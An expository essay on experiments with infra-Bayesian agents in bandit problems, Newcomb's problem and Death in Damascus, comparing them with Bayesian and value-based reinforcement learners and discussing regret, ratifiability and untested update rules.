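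The rivals were Bayesian agents, each certain of one corner of the allowed range. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second pulls the first arm. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

These rivals are easy to beat. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm, because it would expect 0.6 from that arm and 0.5 from the first. The experiment does show that a Bayesian needs a prior that the ranges do not supply, and that a bad prior can lower its reward.

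Ordinary regret is also an odd way to judge this agent, because maximin does not minimise it. An agent that pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 would have a largest expected regret of about 0.19 a round, if whoever sets the odds cannot see which arm it randomly picks. But its guaranteed reward would drop from 0.4 to about 0.36.

The agent can learn from its experience and still be safe. Over a long run, the adversarial-bandit algorithm Exp3 would also guarantee an average reward close to 0.4, because it nearly matches the best single arm. If the odds stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, its average would be close to 0.7.

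### Newcomb's problem without Nirvana

For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor reads this probability and, if its accuracy is α, predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with α = 0.5 guesses. The agent gets $10 whenever the prediction is one-boxing, and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is

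10 × ( p(2α − 1) + 1 − α ) + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

Raising p increases the reward only if 20α is more than 11, so one-boxing is better when accuracy is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing $2. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. The threshold was 0.5005 with the traditional amounts because $1,000 is a much smaller fraction of $1 million than $1 is of $10. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it.

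The program starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. It has a separate belief for each policy on its grid, and each belief already includes the prediction that policy would produce. No belief includes an environment in which the predictor bases its prediction on a different policy, so the program doesn't need Nirvana. In effect, the designers removed the impossible cells of the payoff table by hand, which Nirvana was supposed to make unnecessary.

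An evidential decision theorist could use the same formula and make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues argue that an evidential decision theorist one-boxes without modelling the causal structure correctly, whereas their agent one-boxes for the right reason. An experiment in which both make the same choice cannot show this difference. They would choose differently in the termite letter problem, but that requires an agent that observes something before it acts.

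### Why an ordinary learner may take both boxes

A reinforcement learner that has to discover the rewards for itself can do badly in this kind of problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's reward and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing gives 15 or 5 in the same two cases. The predictor knows how likely the learner is to choose each action, but not which one it will choose.

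Whatever probabilities the learner is using, two-boxing yields 5 more on average than one-boxing. The learner's estimates reflect this, so it two-boxes more often, and the predictor responds by filling the box less often. If the learner's behavior converges, it earns 5 a round, although it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that it keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action given that the agent is following that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring early can keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out what two-boxing would pay.

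This result is compatible with Kosoy's remark that an ordinary learner succeeds in repeated play of the original problem. If the predictor foresees the action itself, a learner that tries two-boxing usually finds the opaque box empty, so its estimates favour one-boxing. If the predictor knows only the probabilities, a learner that rarely two-boxes usually finds the box full when it does.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the traveller. Escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0. If Death can predict only the probabilities, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5 on average. A learner that almost always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot mix evenly, so its policy cannot converge. Bell and colleagues suspect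 that other learners also fail to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs 10 and a win earns 1. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

Aryal and colleagues' program avoids these failures because it evaluates policies instead of actions. They report that it also plays optimally in Death in Damascus, including a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy in that version is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives an expected reward of about 6.7.

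Agents that are not infra-Bayesian can also evaluate policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier models in which learners attach values directly to policies and come to choose the one with the highest expected reward. They suggest that a learner could also estimate a policy's value as a function of its probabilities, though they leave open how practical this would be. The comparison between the infra-Bayesian program and their value-based learners is uneven because the program started with the payoffs, which the learners had to learn.

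### A trap on the better arm

In the last experiment, the program has something to learn. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a trap, which is a small chance of a reward of −1,000 on each pull, while a safe world has no trap.

Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy Bayesian picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The other kind uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as though that hypothesis were true. Both Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead puts the safe and risky worlds into a union without weights, and uses ordinary probabilities only for which arm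 gives more reward.

The table gives cumulative expected regret relative to somebody who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
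| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The trapped arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4.

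In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret therefore equals the regret from a single pull of the trapped arm. The agent learns which arm gives a reward more often, and then avoids it. The greedy Bayesian with the right prior gets the same results. A risky world is the worst case for either arm, so the maximin agent behaves like a Bayesian who is sure the world is risky.

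The greedy Bayesian with a prior of 1% seems to keep pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe reveals the trap. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the observed 65%. Thompson sampling helps very little.

A Bayesian fails in this way only if its prior is badly wrong. A greedy Bayesian that gives a risky world probability r values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the higher-reward arm whenever r is above 0.04. A Bayesian that knew nothing about the risk and started at one half would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The prior of 1% fails because it is below 4% when 99% of worlds are risky.

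In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it a median regret of 39.6. This corresponds to 99 pulls of the poorer arm out of 100, so in a typical run the agent earns about 30 when it could have earned 70. More rounds would not help, because the poorer arm gives the same rewards in safe and risky worlds. Pulling it provides no evidence about the trap, and the regret keeps growing by 0.4 a round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge both the loss and its linear growth.

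If we treat the medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Below that share, the Bayesian loses less from occasional catastrophes than the infra-Bayesian agent loses by always being cautious.

Much of this loss comes from the set the designers chose. It allows the probability of a risky world to be 1, so optimism about safe worlds can't affect the decision. If the designers had good reason to think that at most 2% of worlds were risky, they could have used a credal set in which that probability runs from 0 to 0.02. The higher-reward arm would then be worth at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and a maximin agent would pull it. The agent would also pull it if the designers gave weights to the safe and risky hypotheses, as long as the risky one's weight was below 4%.

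### The update rule still needs a test

None of the four experiments distinguishes the infra-Bayesian update from prior-by-prior updating. With one a-measure, both reduce to Bayes' rule. In the second experiment, the lowest values stay at 0.3 and 0.4 whatever the agent observes. The Newcomb program does not update at all, and in the trap bandit the risky world is the worst case under either rule. An older kind of maximin agent with the same beliefs and grid of policies would therefore make the same choices throughout.

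Testing the new update requires a problem in which the program makes a plan, observes something and then acts. Ellsberg's urn with the "not yellow" hint would be enough, since the two rules choose different colours there when yellow pays 1. Aryal and colleagues say that work on problems with several steps is under way, and that continuous states and large classes of hypotheses remain open. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an online series, already uses supra-POMDPs to formalise repeated versions of the termite letter and counterfactual mugging, but no later implementation that plays them seems to have appeared by early October 2026.
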